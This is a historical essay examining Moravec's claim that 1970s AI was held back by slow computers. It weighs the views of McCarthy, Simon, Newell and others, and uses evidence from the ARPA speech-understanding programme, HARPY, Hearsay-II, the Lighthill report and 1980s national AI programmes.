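McCarthy's claim that computers in 1976 were already adequate depends not only on universality but also on better ideas reducing the computation required by a factor of about a million. He had no example of such a reduction for vision or common sense, though Moravec had not proved that one was impossible.

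### Positions on the three claims

These authors rejected different parts of Moravec's argument. Only McCarthy replied to Moravec directly, so some of the positions below are inferences from their writing.

| Author | Sufficiency claim | Necessity claim | Bottleneck claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minsky and Papert | Rejected: general power does not replace organised knowledge | Not addressed | Rejected |
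| Goldstein and Papert | Rejected | Open: some gains in speed and memory needed | Rejected, except perhaps for vision and speech |
| McCarthy | Doubted, even with a billion times the power | Rejected, more cautiously for vision | Left open |
| Simon | Not addressed directly | No minimum speed in his hypothesis | Rejected for concepts, accepted for applications |
| Newell | Not addressed directly | Not addressed | Not addressed directly: representation a priority |
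| Marr | Rejected: speed does not supply a theory of the task | Not addressed | Put the theory of the task first |

Their case was strongest against the sufficiency claim, where McCarthy's test and the unwritten programs for frames were both strong evidence. Only McCarthy directly denied the necessity claim, and he gave no argument for his opinion. The bottleneck claim depended on where new ideas come from. Simon credited the imagination, but Newell said in his address that people had made major conceptual advances in computer science, such as time-sharing, computer networks and networked personal computers, by living with new equipment, without controlled experiments. He believed that AI also learned its main lessons from practice, and he warned that "peculiar twists in the evolution of computer science hardware and software" could distort them.

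## Speech and vision as exceptions where computing power counted

Goldstein and Papert, and more tentatively Simon, made an exception for vision and speech when they denied that hardware was AI's main limit. If they were right, Moravec's argument already held for part of the field, and the dispute was about how large that part was.

### Why perception seemed different

Goldstein and Papert gave no reason for the exception beyond calling vision and speech "special purpose applications". Simon offered a reason when he explained why robots lagged behind expert systems. He said that mammals' senses and limbs have had 400 million years to evolve, and that the retina computes rapidly and in parallel. The newer parts of the brain, which people use for abstract thought, have had only a couple of million years, and he described them as slow, serial and rather crude. He concluded that it is easier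 to automate professors than bulldozer drivers.

This is a principled distinction, since a serial computer might keep up with a slow serial process but not with a retina. But it fits awkwardly with Simon's account of chess, in which a grandmaster's skill consists largely of recognising patterns. He could have replied that a chess program receives the position as symbols and never has to find the pieces in an image. The same reply would work for a medical program whose user types in the symptoms, but not for a robot, which has to get its symbols from a camera. Moravec later accepted much the same division but drew the opposite lesson. He wrote in *Ripples and Puddles* that the belief that existing hardware is sufficient can seem plausible for reasoning but is "preposterous for sensing", because eyes and ears take in megabytes of data a second.

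Speech, however, involves far less data than vision. Programs at Carnegie Mellon sampled speech 10,000 times a second at nine bits per sample, or 90,000 bits per second. Moravec's ten one-million-pixel images a second, at eight bits per pixel, come to 80 million bits per second, almost 900 times as much. A PDP-10 was slow for speech but far too slow for human-like vision, so researchers had a better chance of building and comparing complete systems for speech.

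### ARPA's targets for 1976

The best comparison of the period came from a five-year programme that ARPA began in 1971. It followed the advice of a study group that included Newell and Raj Reddy, who worked on speech at Carnegie Mellon. The group set unusually definite targets, which *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System* (Erman, Hayes-Roth and colleagues, 1980) lists in full. By 1976 a system was to accept connected speech, in which words run together, from many cooperative speakers in a quiet room. It would have a 1,000-word vocabulary, a highly artificial grammar and a narrow task. It was to misinterpret fewer than 10% of sentences and run in a few times real time on a computer that executed 100 million instructions per second.

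No AI laboratory had such a computer. It would have been about 260 times as fast as the KA10, so the study group expected speech to need far more computing power than researchers had. In *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*, Reddy converts the target into about 300 million instructions per second of speech, which makes it possible to compare programs on different machines.

Carnegie Mellon entered two systems, Hearsay-II and HARPY. BBN built HWIM ("Hear What I Mean"), and the System Development Corporation (SDC) in California built another. The Stanford Research Institute's system never became fully operational on a large vocabulary.

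### Hearsay-II's blackboard

Hearsay-II answered questions about a collection of abstracts of AI papers. Its designers divided what they knew about speech among separate programs called *knowledge sources*. One contained rules for how sounds form syllables, for example, and another contained the grammar. The programs interacted only by reading and writing *hypotheses*, or partial interpretations, in a shared store called the *blackboard*, which had separate levels for sounds, syllables, words and phrases.

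Erman and colleagues follow the system through the question "Are any by Feigenbaum and Feldman?", which took 2.25 seconds to say:

1. One program cuts the sound into segments and compares each with 98 stored speech sounds.
2. Others propose syllables, and then words that contain them. At each syllable this typically produces about 50 candidates from the vocabulary of 1,011 words.
3. Another picks out promising sequences of words, using a simplified grammar that takes less than 1% of the time of the full one.
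4. The system extends the best sequences. It asks the grammar which words could come before or after, and checks those words against the sound.
5. When it has both "are any" and "by Feigenbaum and Feldman", it joins them into a complete sentence. It tries a few rivals, such as sentences beginning "are Reddy", and then stops.

The system made up for a slow computer with a *scheduler*, a heuristic that chose what to do at each moment by estimating which waiting action would help most. Erman and Lesser (1978) explained in *Hearsay-II* that more than 200 actions were often waiting, and that the system could consider carrying out all of them only with "very, very large amounts of processing power."

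Choosing was hard because the early evidence was poor. The programs that worked upwards from the sound proposed only about 75% of the words actually spoken, and a correct word ranked, on average, between fourth and fifth among about 20 competitors. If the system dropped the right word too early, it could fail to recognize the sentence.

### HARPY's network and beam

HARPY grew out of two earlier Carnegie Mellon programs. Hearsay-I (1972) followed the most promising interpretation first. Dragon, which James Baker demonstrated in 1974, represented all permitted sentences as a single network and searched every path through it. Bruce Lowerre systematically compared their design choices and combined the best of them, as he explains in the abstract of his thesis, *The Harpy speech recognition system*.

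HARPY did much of its computation before it received any speech. A separate program, the compiler, turned the grammar into a network of words in which every path from start to finish was a permitted sentence. It then replaced each word with a smaller network of its possible pronunciations, and applied rules for how sounds change where two words meet. For the abstracts task, the finished network had 15,000 nodes, each labelled with a speech sound, and took 13 hours to compile on a KL10.

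To recognise a sentence, HARPY looked for the path whose sounds best matched the recording. It used *beam search*, which works through the sound from left to right:

1. Start with the paths that are still in the running.
2. Extend each one to every node that can follow it, and score the new node against the next segment of sound.
3. If several paths reach the same node, keep the one with the best total score.
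4. Drop every path whose score falls too far below the best, and go on to the next segment.

If the limit is 10 points and the best path has 90, the program keeps a path with 83, which may overtake the leader later, and drops one with 75. It keeps many paths when the sound is unclear and their scores are similar, but runs quickly when one path is plainly ahead because it keeps few others. HARPY typically had to match only about 3% of the nodes, or roughly 450 of the 15,000, whereas Dragon's method would have required matching all of them.

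### Accuracy and computation in the final tests

The table gives the September 1976 results that Erman and colleagues report. The branching factor here is the average number of words that the grammar allows next. A semantic error is a sentence that the system misinterpreted, so a wrong word that left the meaning intact did not count.

| System | Test sentences | Speakers | Branching factor | Semantic errors | Million instructions per second of speech |
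|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | – | Many | – | Under 10% | About 300 |
| HARPY | 184 | 5 | 33 | 5% | 28 |
| Hearsay-II | 22 | 1 | 33 and 46 | 9% and 26% | 85 |
| HWIM | 124 | 3 | 196 | 56% | 500 |
| SDC | 54 | 1 | 105 | 76% | 92 |

HARPY was the only system that clearly met the targets. It recognised 91% of the sentences without a wrong word. By the end of the year, further work had reduced Hearsay-II's computation to 60 million instructions per second of speech.

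HWIM and SDC's system had to handle much looser grammars, so their error rates are little evidence of the merits of their designs. HARPY and Hearsay-II can be compared more fairly because they shared a task and a grammar, but 9% of 22 sentences is only two mistakes, too few to establish that HARPY was more accurate. In a larger test that Reddy reports, Hearsay-II misinterpreted about 16% of roughly 100 sentences, although these came from its own training data. HARPY was therefore probably more accurate than Hearsay-II, and it was certainly faster.

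Neither HARPY nor Hearsay-II ran in real time on an AI laboratory's computer. At the KL10's average speed, with no other users on the machine, a typical 2.6-second sentence would have taken HARPY about 40 seconds and Hearsay-II about two minutes. HARPY also used 256K words of memory, as much as a PDP-10 could hold, and Reddy put its cost at $5 per sentence.

### More search with less computation

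HARPY used a third of Hearsay-II's computation and less than a tenth of what the study group had allowed, which does not fit the common account of its success as a victory of computing power over knowledge. It also relied on knowledge, using the same grammar and sound-analysis programs as Hearsay-II and better rules for how words run together.

Including compilation changes the comparison only slightly. Compiling took thirteen hours on a KL10, or about 84 billion instructions. HARPY saved 57 million instructions per second of speech, so it made up for the compilation after about 25 minutes of speech.

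HARPY searched more widely than Hearsay-II. Hearsay-II spent much of its computation on deciding what to do next and passing results through the blackboard, so it could examine fewer possibilities. This counts against the common assumption of the period that guiding a search carefully always saves work. The guidance itself takes computation, and a simple program that keeps many options open can need less computation overall and be less likely to discard the right answer.

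Erman and colleagues gave three reasons for HARPY's greater accuracy, and each supports a different side of the argument about raw power:

- HARPY's efficiency let it keep doubtful paths alive for longer, which supports the view that wider search can make up for uncertain judgement.
- Its rules for word boundaries were better, which supports the knowledge principle.
- Its builders had debugged and tuned it much more thoroughly, partly because tests cost less to run, which supports the bottleneck claim.

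Testing could take a long time. On a KL10, a run of 184 sentences of average length would take HARPY about two hours, Hearsay-II more than six and HWIM about 37. A team that can run a test every two hours will find more mistakes than one that has to wait a day and a half. HARPY was faster because of its better design, but a faster computer would have given the other teams the same benefit. HARPY's team did not have this advantage when it changed the grammar, because it then had to compile the network again.

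Another comparison within Carnegie Mellon helps to separate the effect of search from that of knowledge. Dragon, which searched exhaustively, used five to ten times as much computation as Hearsay-I, and its sentence error rate over a range of tasks was 51%, against 69% for Hearsay-I. Exhaustive search improved accuracy here, although the two programs also differed in how they represented knowledge.

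The other comparison tested Hearsay-II on 34 sentences under different constraints. With a 250-word vocabulary and a tight grammar, it made two errors. Raising the vocabulary to 1,011 words doubled both the errors and the computing time. Keeping 250 words but using the loosest grammar raised the errors to seven and multiplied the time by 3.4. Restricting which words could come next helped more than reducing the vocabulary, which is good evidence for the value of knowledge.

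None of these experiments ran the same program on computers of different speeds under a fixed time limit, so they cannot show what faster hardware alone would have achieved. They do refute the claim that computing power was sufficient for speech at the speeds then available, because HWIM used far more computation than HARPY and still failed on its harder task. They also show how unreliable estimates of the computation a task requires could be, since some of the best-informed people in the field had overestimated it by a factor of ten.

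### Trading search against knowledge

Reddy saw the programme as evidence for the value of knowledge, calling it one of the few cases in AI in which adding knowledge had demonstrably made a system faster as well as more accurate. He later believed that even Hearsay-I's organisation would have been good enough to meet ARPA's targets if its builders had known as much about speech sounds in 1972 as they did five years later.

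But he also explained why that knowledge had taken so long to acquire. A designer faced 10 to 15 decisions with three to ten options each, which he estimated gave between a million and a hundred million possible systems. Because the decisions affected one another, nobody could judge one without building a complete system around it. His group therefore built a series of systems that it expected to throw away. The researchers' own search for a design also faced a combinatorial explosion, but here faster experiments directly help.

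Erman and colleagues admired HARPY's structure for tasks with a simple, restricted language, but expected trouble when a task needed kinds of knowledge that would not fit into one network. They predicted that researchers would increasingly choose Hearsay-II as a model for knowledge-based programs. They noted that the falling costs of memory and processing were one answer to worries about the size of HARPY's networks. Steven Rubin was already using HARPY's design to interpret images. Reddy reported that a version of HARPY divided among several processors ran faster than real time on some tasks.

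In his 1988 presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Reddy described a trade-off between search and knowledge. A program that lacks knowledge can make up for it by searching, as the best chess programs did, and one with enough knowledge needs little or no search. On this view, the cheaper computation becomes, the more often it makes sense to search instead of spending years writing down what experts know.

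The trade also weakens the idea that perception was a special case. Reddy wrote that speech raised the same issues as the rest of AI, including uncertain evidence, large searches and the difficulty of acquiring knowledge. He thought it differed mainly in its standard of success, because people understand speech accurately and at once, and a machine must do the same to be useful. Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar concession in 1987 for tasks that require a fixed level of performance.

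### IBM's statistical approach

A group at IBM worked on speech throughout these years without ARPA's restrictions on grammar and task. It treated recognition as a problem in probability. Given a recorded sound *A*, the program looks for the sequence of words *W* that makes the following product as large as possible:

P(*W*) × P(*A* | *W*).

P(*W*) is the probability that someone would say those words at all, and P(*A* | *W*) is the probability that the words would produce that sound. Suppose "till Bob rings" is 1.25 times as likely as "tell Bob rings" to produce the recorded sound. If people say "tell Bob rings" ten times as often, the product of its two probabilities is eight times as large, and the program chooses "tell".

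The program estimates both probabilities from examples of text and speech, so it needs no explanation of why "tell" is more likely. Collected data and computation replace much of the work that a knowledge engineer would do by interviewing experts. Dragon had used a similar probabilistic model, and Baker co-wrote both IBM papers, from 1976 and 1978, in the reference list of *The Hearsay-II Speech-Understanding System*. HARPY kept Dragon's network but dropped its probabilities for moving from one node to the next.

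IBM's work stood apart from mainstream AI partly because their goals differed. In *A Framework For Speech Understanding*, Paxton (1977) reserved the term "speech understanding" for systems that relied heavily on grammar, meaning and context. Erman and colleagues mentioned IBM only in a footnote to their comparison of systems, explaining that IBM's goals allowed little reliance on such constraints and that people usually called such work "speech recognition".

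The label mattered because AI researchers regarded understanding as their subject. Kender (1977) stressed understanding rather than recognition when he chose what to include in *An Annotated Bibliography of Natural Language and Speech Understanding Systems*. He listed HARPY, the most successful product of ARPA's speech understanding programme, under recognition, together with Dragon and IBM's system. He listed Hearsay-II, HWIM and the Stanford Research Institute's system under understanding.

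The statistical approach does not fit entirely on either side of the dispute over raw power. Its tables of probabilities are a very specific form of knowledge, but people do not write them down. A faster computer helps to produce and use the tables, but only if there are enough examples to count. Robert Mercer of the IBM group emphasized the examples in 1985, when he said "There is no data like more data", as Kube-Dojo's *The DARPA SUR Program* records.

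### Ten minutes of computing per metre

Vision had no comparable programme with common targets, but the running times of individual programs indicate how far the machines fell short. The best documented is Moravec's program for the Stanford Cart, a robot vehicle he worked on from 1974 to 1979. The program took pictures from several positions with a sliding camera, found about 100 distinctive features in them, and calculated their positions in three dimensions. According to *Slow, risky 3D navigation (1 MIPS)*, a short account of the project, the cart stopped to compute for about 10 minutes per metre and lost track of its position about every 20 metres.

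At that rate, the cart typically ran for more than three hours before making a navigation error, and Moravec would have needed several runs that long to tell whether a fix had made such errors less common.

The program managed even this pace only because it ignored nearly everything in each picture. Processing every point took much more computation. The simple operation that Moravec timed for his 1976 estimate took about 58 instructions per point at the KA10's average speed. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he allows a similar number, about 100 instructions, to detect one edge or movement, and concludes that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS. A KL10 would have needed more than nine minutes to do one second of the retina's work, which does not include identifying objects. HARPY's task, by comparison, required only 28 MIPS for real time.

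Other vision researchers worked on different parts of the problem and reached different conclusions. In its *1968–1969 Progress Report*, the MIT group warned against letting new technology, such as optical radar, distract it from a deeper problem. The group thought the secret of human vision was the viewer's ability to "combine what he sees with what he knows about his world". It concentrated on working out the three-dimensional structure of a scene from a single picture. Work on that problem was obviously short of ideas, because one picture is consistent with many scenes and speed alone cannot determine which a program should prefer. Moravec took several pictures from known positions, which made the geometry much simpler, so he was limited mainly by the speed of his computer.

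Both experiences were real, and each gave the researcher good reason to think his own obstacle was the main one. McCarthy proposed that Moravec demonstrate human-level vision slowly, on one picture, which addressed the missing ideas but not the time spent waiting for the computer.

Some robotics groups tried to speed up vision by building their own hardware. In his 1998 reply to Hanson, Moravec recalled that they had wasted a lot of effort on cheap special-purpose supercomputers, because the machines and their compilers always took about five years to get working. By his estimate of the trend in the 1970s, an ordinary computer at the same price would be ten times as powerful by then.

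## How funding, equipment and publication shaped the attention given to hardware

A laboratory that wanted much more computing power than a PDP-10 had to persuade a sponsor to pay for it. Moravec thought researchers had kept quiet about how slow their machines were because they feared for their funding. He also attributed the neglect of computing power to wishful thinking, a feeling that nothing could be done, and scientific snobbery. These four explanations leave out the possibility that his opponents found their own arguments convincing.

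If researchers kept quiet about hardware to protect their grants, they should have been franker in private than in public, and they should have talked about it more once sponsors were eager to buy it. If they sincerely thought hardware was secondary, what they said should have depended little on their audience or the money available.

### The price of more computing power

Moravec's 1976 and 1978 essays give the prices a sponsor would have faced. The last column uses his estimate that the brain has the computing power of about a million PDP-10s.

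| Equipment | Price | Power, in KA10s | Times too slow to match the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| KA10 system, when new | $0.5 million | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Largest scientific computer | $10 million | 100 | 10,000 |
| A million small computers | $1 billion | Somewhat under 1,000,000 | Slightly more than 1 |

The largest scientific computers provided about five times as much computing per dollar as a KA10. But each cost as much as 20 KA10 systems, and the AI laboratories had written most of their software for the PDP-10. A scientific computer would still have transformed Moravec's own research, because the changes he wanted to try made his vision program 10 or 100 times slower. A sponsor who considered human-level AI unaffordable could therefore still have had a good reason to buy a faster computer.

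At the end of the 1976 essay, Moravec urged AI researchers to follow physics, aeronautics and meteorology, recognise their "desperate need for more computing", and do something about it. Those sciences could justify the expense more easily. Meteorologists had equations for the atmosphere, so they could tell a sponsor how much computing a more detailed forecast required. AI researchers had nothing comparable, and when McCarthy asked for a demonstration of human-level vision on a single picture, however slow, nobody could provide one.

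### Edinburgh's PDP-10 and the Lighthill report

In Britain, a request for American computers became part of a dispute that cost AI much of its funding. Donald Michie had started the Edinburgh group in 1963, and in 1967 the psychologist Richard Gregory and the theoretical chemist Christopher Longuet-Higgins moved from Cambridge to join him. Howe (2007) recalls in *Artificial Intelligence at Edinburgh University* that the three disagreed from the outset about the aims of the subject. Michie wanted to find design principles for intelligent robots, while the other two wanted to use computers to study the mind. Jon Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, says the department also quarrelled over administrative duties and access to computer equipment. Gregory left in 1970.

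The Science Research Council, the group's main sponsor, then asked Lighthill to review the field. Accounts of its motives differ:

- Howe, who had taken over Gregory's group and later ran the department, attributes the review to the discord at Edinburgh.
- Bushell writes that the council was disappointed with the results of British AI research. It also seems to have worried about cost, because Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers.
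- Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, argues from Lighthill's papers that the council gave him a preliminary steer. Agar traces the report's criticisms to Lighthill's lifelong belief that the best research is closely tied to practical problems.
- James Fleck, whose 1982 study of the field Agar quotes, describes hostility from other departments, which had heavy teaching loads and resented AI's publicity and its concentration of talent.

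These explanations are compatible, and only Bushell's directly involves the cost of computers. None of them suggests that the council considered whether the computers used in AI were far too slow for the field's goals.

Michie's request did not depend on speed either. In his comment on the report, which Chilton Computing reproduces, he wrote that a PDP-10 was essential mainly for access to the AI software that the big American laboratories were accumulating. British machines had no suitable equivalent. He compared making do with general scientific software to asking plasma physicists to borrow accelerators from particle physicists. He admitted that importing an American machine was embarrassing, and proposed a project to write AI software for British computers that could be fully under way by about 1977. The best-known British dispute over AI hardware was therefore mainly about compatibility.

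Lighthill divided AI into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, category C was the use of computers to study the nervous system, and category B, which he called "Building Robots", was supposed to connect them. He supported the aims of A and C but saw little justification for B. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed. He thought rejecting AI as a whole and giving it "privileged access to the money tap" would be equally disastrous.

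Funding for basic AI research in Britain dried up quickly after the report, according to Bushell. In 1974 Edinburgh reorganised its AI work into one department, with a separate unit for Michie, and Longuet-Higgins left for Sussex. The Edinburgh group had built Freddy II, a robot that could assemble objects from a heap of parts, but over the next decade, by Howe's account, the new department worked mainly on automated reasoning, models of thinking, children's learning and the theory of computation. The change reduced work on robot vision, where slow computers were most obviously a problem.

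People involved disagreed about how much harm the report did. Howe describes a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics that lasted a decade. Chilton Computing's overview has almost the same sentence, so the two are probably not independent. Lighthill, however, wrote in a 1982 letter quoted by Agar that the reorganisation after his report had greatly helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. But that same year Needham and the mathematician Peter Swinnerton-Dyer recommended a "significant upgrading" of Edinburgh's staff and facilities, and the department had only four academic staff before new government money arrived in 1983.

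Within a few years, Edinburgh researchers got access to a DECsystem-10, DEC's new name for the PDP-10. David Warren used it to develop his version of Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Michie had wanted the machine partly for robotics, but it became best known for work on symbolic reasoning.

### ARPA and the laboratories' proposals

American laboratories were much better funded than British ones. Michie put the American effort at at least twenty times the size of Britain's. But the American laboratories depended heavily on ARPA, which had given them large grants with few conditions in the 1960s. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Defense Department from paying for research without a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function. Congress relaxed the wording a year later, but ARPA continued to look for work related to its military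 mission. During the 1970s it increasingly expected AI projects to produce definite results, as it did in its speech programme.

*Proposal to ARPA for Research on Artificial Intelligence at M.I.T., 1970–1971* (Minsky and Papert, 1970) promises practical systems for handling objects under visual control, understanding written language, and doing advanced applied mathematics. None of these purposes is specifically military. Minsky and Papert told ARPA that the most important problems in AI concerned the use of many different kinds of knowledge in one system. The proposal treats hardware as a subject for theory, in a list of trade-offs to study, such as memory size against computation time and serial against parallel machines.

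The proposal also contains evidence that computing power was limiting the laboratory's work. MIT researchers were developing a programming language called PLANNER, in which a programmer could set up *demons*, instructions that run when a certain kind of event occurs. In a chess program, for example, a demon could intercept any proposed move of the king and call a procedure to decide whether the right to castle was still important. Checking continually for every such condition in an ordinary language would have taken too much computation to be practical. PLANNER could do the checking centrally, with an amount of computation that Minsky and Papert called large but not impossible.

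The laboratory needed a smaller program for practical use, so four of its members wrote MICRO-PLANNER, a simplified version. Its demons were efficient enough only if they watched for simple patterns, and nobody yet knew how much computation more elaborate conditions would require. Minsky and Papert suggested that clever compilation might reduce it. They responded to a limit on computing power by looking for a better program, which Moravec complained AI researchers always did.

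A proposal is weak evidence of what its writers privately believed. Minsky and Papert may have emphasised knowledge because they could promise ARPA progress on it, whereas they would have had to ask for a faster computer. McCarthy's *Comments on "The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence" by Hans Moravec* are more revealing, because he was replying to his own student and had no sponsor to reassure. He still wrote that existing computers could achieve human-level intelligence if people programmed them well enough, so his private position, at least, matched his public one.

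### Lisp machines

AI laboratories did try to get better computers. Carnegie Mellon proposed a computer called C.ai in 1971. It was never built, but the university did build C.mmp, which connected 16 of DEC's smaller PDP-11 computers. At MIT in the mid-1970s, a group led by Richard Greenblatt began building the *Lisp machine*, a computer designed to run Lisp efficiently for one person at a time. By the early 1980s, Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. were selling such computers for roughly $100,000 each.

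Moravec's measure of compute power helps to explain why researchers wanted them. By his 1976 estimate, each of the usual conveniences of a PDP-10 reduced the power that a user could actually apply:

| How the researcher used the PDP-10 | Compute power (bits per second) |
|---|---|
| Alone, in the best machine code | 10,000,000 |
| Sharing it with other users | 1,000,000 |
| Sharing it, in a moderately efficient high-level language | 100,000 |
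| Sharing it, in an interpreted language | 10,000 |

A Lisp machine reduced these losses because it had only one user and special circuits for Lisp. If it had eliminated the losses, the researcher in the last row would have gained a factor of 1,000. The actual gain was smaller because many researchers already compiled their finished Lisp programs. But even the full gain would only have brought the researcher to the first row, where Moravec's estimate of a millionfold gap begins.

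Researchers who wanted Lisp machines clearly thought that computing speed affected their work. They wanted the kinds of programs they already wrote to run faster and be easier to develop. They could want ten or a hundred times as much power for this without accepting Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, and still believe that AI's main problem was knowledge.

### National programmes in the 1980s

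Governments began spending much more on AI hardware in the 1980s. Japan started its ten-year Fifth Generation project in 1982. In 1983 the US Defense Department's research agency, DARPA (formerly ARPA), began the Strategic Computing Initiative and spent about a billion dollars on it over the next decade. Britain's Alvey Programme, a £350 million joint effort by government and industry, began the same year.

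Japan's Fifth Generation project was meant to make symbolic reasoning faster. Its engineers designed parallel computers for logic programming and measured their speed in logical inferences per second instead of ordinary instructions. According to Howe, Warren's Prolog strongly influenced the project. The planners thought computing power was important, but they wanted to use it for the kind of program the knowledge-based mainstream already favoured. They expected people to supply the knowledge and the new computers to draw conclusions from it.

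The American programme had more varied aims, including expert systems to help pilots and naval commanders, and a vehicle that was to drive itself by vision. The programme's planners expected the vehicle to need far faster computers than any then available, which was close to Moravec's view of perception. DARPA also supported the Connection Machine, a computer with up to 65,536 simple processors that exchanged messages through a network. In this respect it resembled Moravec's proposal of 1976, but Danny Hillis had conceived it at MIT as hardware for knowledge representation, to search large networks of stored facts.

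The Alvey programme supported research on both reasoning and perception. At Edinburgh, it helped the AI department grow from four to 15 academic staff, working on robotics, expert systems, mathematical reasoning and language. It also gave a new speech centre major funding for five years to demonstrate real-time recognition of continuous speech.

None of these programmes was designed to test the raw power argument. A direct test would have run the same program, with the same knowledge, on computers of very different speeds and measured how much its performance improved. The programmes instead changed the computers, languages, knowledge and tasks together, because governments wanted useful technology and feared falling behind foreign competitors. Even a complete success would not have shown how much of the improvement came from speed.

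### The market for expert systems

Expert systems sold well in the 1980s partly because they could run on affordable computers. At 1 MIPS, a program can execute 1,000 instructions for each of 1,000 rules every second, which is ample for advice that would otherwise take hours or days to get. Companies that needed such advice rewarded people who could obtain the right rules from their experts, and had no reason to pay for a computer a thousand times faster.

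Howe recalls that British companies "bombarded" the Edinburgh department with requests for technical help in the early 1980s. In 1983 he set up a separate institute to meet the demand. It eventually employed about 20 technical staff and took in almost £1 million a year, mainly for work on planning, scheduling and decision support. The department also started a master's degree in knowledge-based systems, an increasingly common name for expert systems. For many years the degree produced 40 to 50 graduates annually, more than most of the faculty's other taught postgraduate courses.

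In the United States, some of the leading researchers also founded or advised companies. Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), the transcript of a reunion of expert-systems pioneers, lists Feigenbaum with two firms, including Teknowledge. But he had published his case for knowledge over inference methods in 1977, before the boom, so commercial interest cannot explain how he came to his view. The market probably attracted other people to his approach more than it shaped his own opinion.

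At the reunion, Feigenbaum said his group had at first looked for a "gold bar", an expert's knowledge and judgement in one package. He contrasted this with the "gold dust" of later machine learning, which needs perhaps 100,000 labelled examples and a huge amount of computing. His group had worked with a couple of hundred medical cases, each with a doctor's explanation of the diagnosis. Reid Smith, who had applied AI at the oil-services company Schlumberger, recalled that they never had enough labelled examples for that kind of learning. Both were speaking in 2018, when they already knew that machine learning had succeeded, but their memories suggest a practical reason for neglecting hardware that is not on Moravec's list. Without large collections of data, a much faster computer would have been little use to anyone who wanted a program to learn from examples.

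By the late 1980s, ordinary workstations and personal computers could run many expert systems well enough, and customers stopped buying Lisp machines, which were designed for AI work. The manufacturers' collapse gave investors a reason to avoid specialised AI computers, although it happened because cheaper general-purpose computers were improving quickly.

### From laboratory memo to science-fiction magazine

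Moravec first set out his argument in a laboratory essay in May 1976 and revised it repeatedly over the next two years. *Intelligent Machines* (Moravec, 1977) added the question of "What to do Afterwards" to the subtitle. *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (Moravec, 1978) began with the hopes that early computers had raised in John von Neumann and Alan Turing. The longer 1978 version reached the public the following year in *Analog*, a science-fiction magazine that also published articles about science.

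The essay changed as its audience widened. The 1978 version has a new final part in which intelligent machines take over from biological evolution. Moravec also complains more directly about equipment in the introduction, saying that AI research had centred on computers "less powerful than absolutely necessary". Readers of *Analog* probably welcomed the speculation about the future, but it made the piece easier for AI researchers to dismiss. A professional journal might have asked him to separate the calculation from his ideas about whales, squid and the future of life, and to answer the objections McCarthy had already raised.

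Moravec's colleagues did not ignore him. His 1976 acknowledgements thank McCarthy and other members of the laboratory, and McCarthy's comments followed within 17 days. Moravec may never have sent the argument to an AI journal, so its publication in *Analog* does not show that those journals rejected it. But a researcher who read only the professional literature could easily have missed the fullest case for raw power.

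McCarthy saw a different weakness in much of the work that AI researchers did publish. In his review of the Lighthill report, he called it the "look ma, no hands" disease. Someone would program a computer to do something new and publish a paper saying that it had worked, often without a coherent account of how. His example was an AI newsletter that printed the scores of computer chess games as if the programs were human players. He wanted to know why a program had missed the right move and how a later one could avoid the same mistake.

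Such papers made it hard to judge how much hardware mattered. If a paper reports only that a program succeeded, readers cannot tell whether the program's knowledge, search method or computer was responsible. McCarthy's remedy, studying the mechanisms of intelligence, would have made the papers more informative. But it would not have encouraged anyone to run an old program on a faster computer, because that experiment introduces no new mechanism.

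Short academic projects were another obstacle to work on hardware. Lenat and Feigenbaum remarked in 1987 that the field relied on two-year thesis projects. A student could write and test a new program in two years, but the special-purpose computers that robotics groups built took about five. Students therefore had good reason to choose topics that suited the machine they already had.

### Testing Moravec's four explanations

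The evidence that researchers kept quiet about hardware for fear of losing funding is mixed. In Britain, the cost of American computers seems to have contributed to a review that damaged the field, so asking for hardware carried a risk. Researchers still asked for it. Michie argued for a PDP-10 in the same volume as Lighthill's attack, Carnegie Mellon presented its plans for C.ai to ARPA, and Feigenbaum put inadequate hardware first in his published list of problems in 1977. These requests were much safer than Moravec's claim, because a sponsor can buy a machine a hundred times faster but may give up if told that the field needs a million times more computing power. Moravec named nobody who had kept quiet for fear of losing funding, and McCarthy's private comments count against that explanation in the case Moravec knew best.

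The arguments for discounting computing power must have had an influence of their own, because researchers kept making them after money for hardware became available. By the mid-1980s, governments were paying for faster AI computers, so researchers no longer had much to fear from saying that they needed them. Yet Simon still said in 1985 that imagination had been the main limit on AI's concepts, and Lenat and Feigenbaum still called the enthusiasm for parallel hardware a distraction in 1987. Commercial success gave the builders of expert systems a new reason to emphasise knowledge, but it does not explain Simon's view.

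The feeling that nothing could be done has better support. By Moravec's figures, a computer equal to the brain would have cost about 2,000 times as much as a new KA10 system in 1976. No laboratory could have bought one, and those that waited would get faster computers without paying for their development. Resignation was therefore reasonable for anyone who thought only about the full millionfold gap. It was a poor reason to ignore smaller improvements, since a hundredfold improvement would have made some of Moravec's experiments practical. The efforts to build C.mmp and the Lisp machine show that many researchers did not ignore these smaller improvements.

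Wishful thinking is harder to test as an explanation because optimism was common on every side. McCarthy had bet £250 that a computer would play chess better than an experienced amateur by 1978. In his review, he criticised inventors of general problem-solving schemes who had published predictions of what computers would achieve and by when. These examples support Moravec's charge that researchers expected too much of clever methods. But Moravec expected affordable human-equivalent computing power by 1986, and hoped to have useful software for it. Optimism explains why people persisted with an approach after disappointing results, but not why most of them chose knowledge over hardware.

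The charge of scientific snobbery is partly true of some influential researchers. In 2004 Moravec recalled McCarthy's joke that human-level AI needed "2 Newtons and 3 Einsteins". Moravec had complained about a very similar comparison with theoretical physics in 1976. McCarthy's review describes AI's main scientific work as the study of information and problem solving, independently of applications and of how people or animals do it. Sutherland had called solving problems by sheer search scientifically uninteresting.

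But McCarthy also valued experiments, and he criticised mathematicians who worked only on theories they could already express mathematically. Feigenbaum's group, which spent years collecting practical rules from chemists and physicians, fits the description even less well. Its members did the slow, incremental engineering that Moravec recommended, and they still thought knowledge mattered more than speed.

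## Was the neglect reasonable on the evidence available by 1988?

Whether the neglect was reasonable depends on what researchers had published by 1988 and what anyone could have calculated from it. Later successes and failures cannot settle the question, because a reasonable belief can turn out to be false. Attitudes in the mid-1970s must be judged on the evidence available then, which excludes networks trained in 1987.

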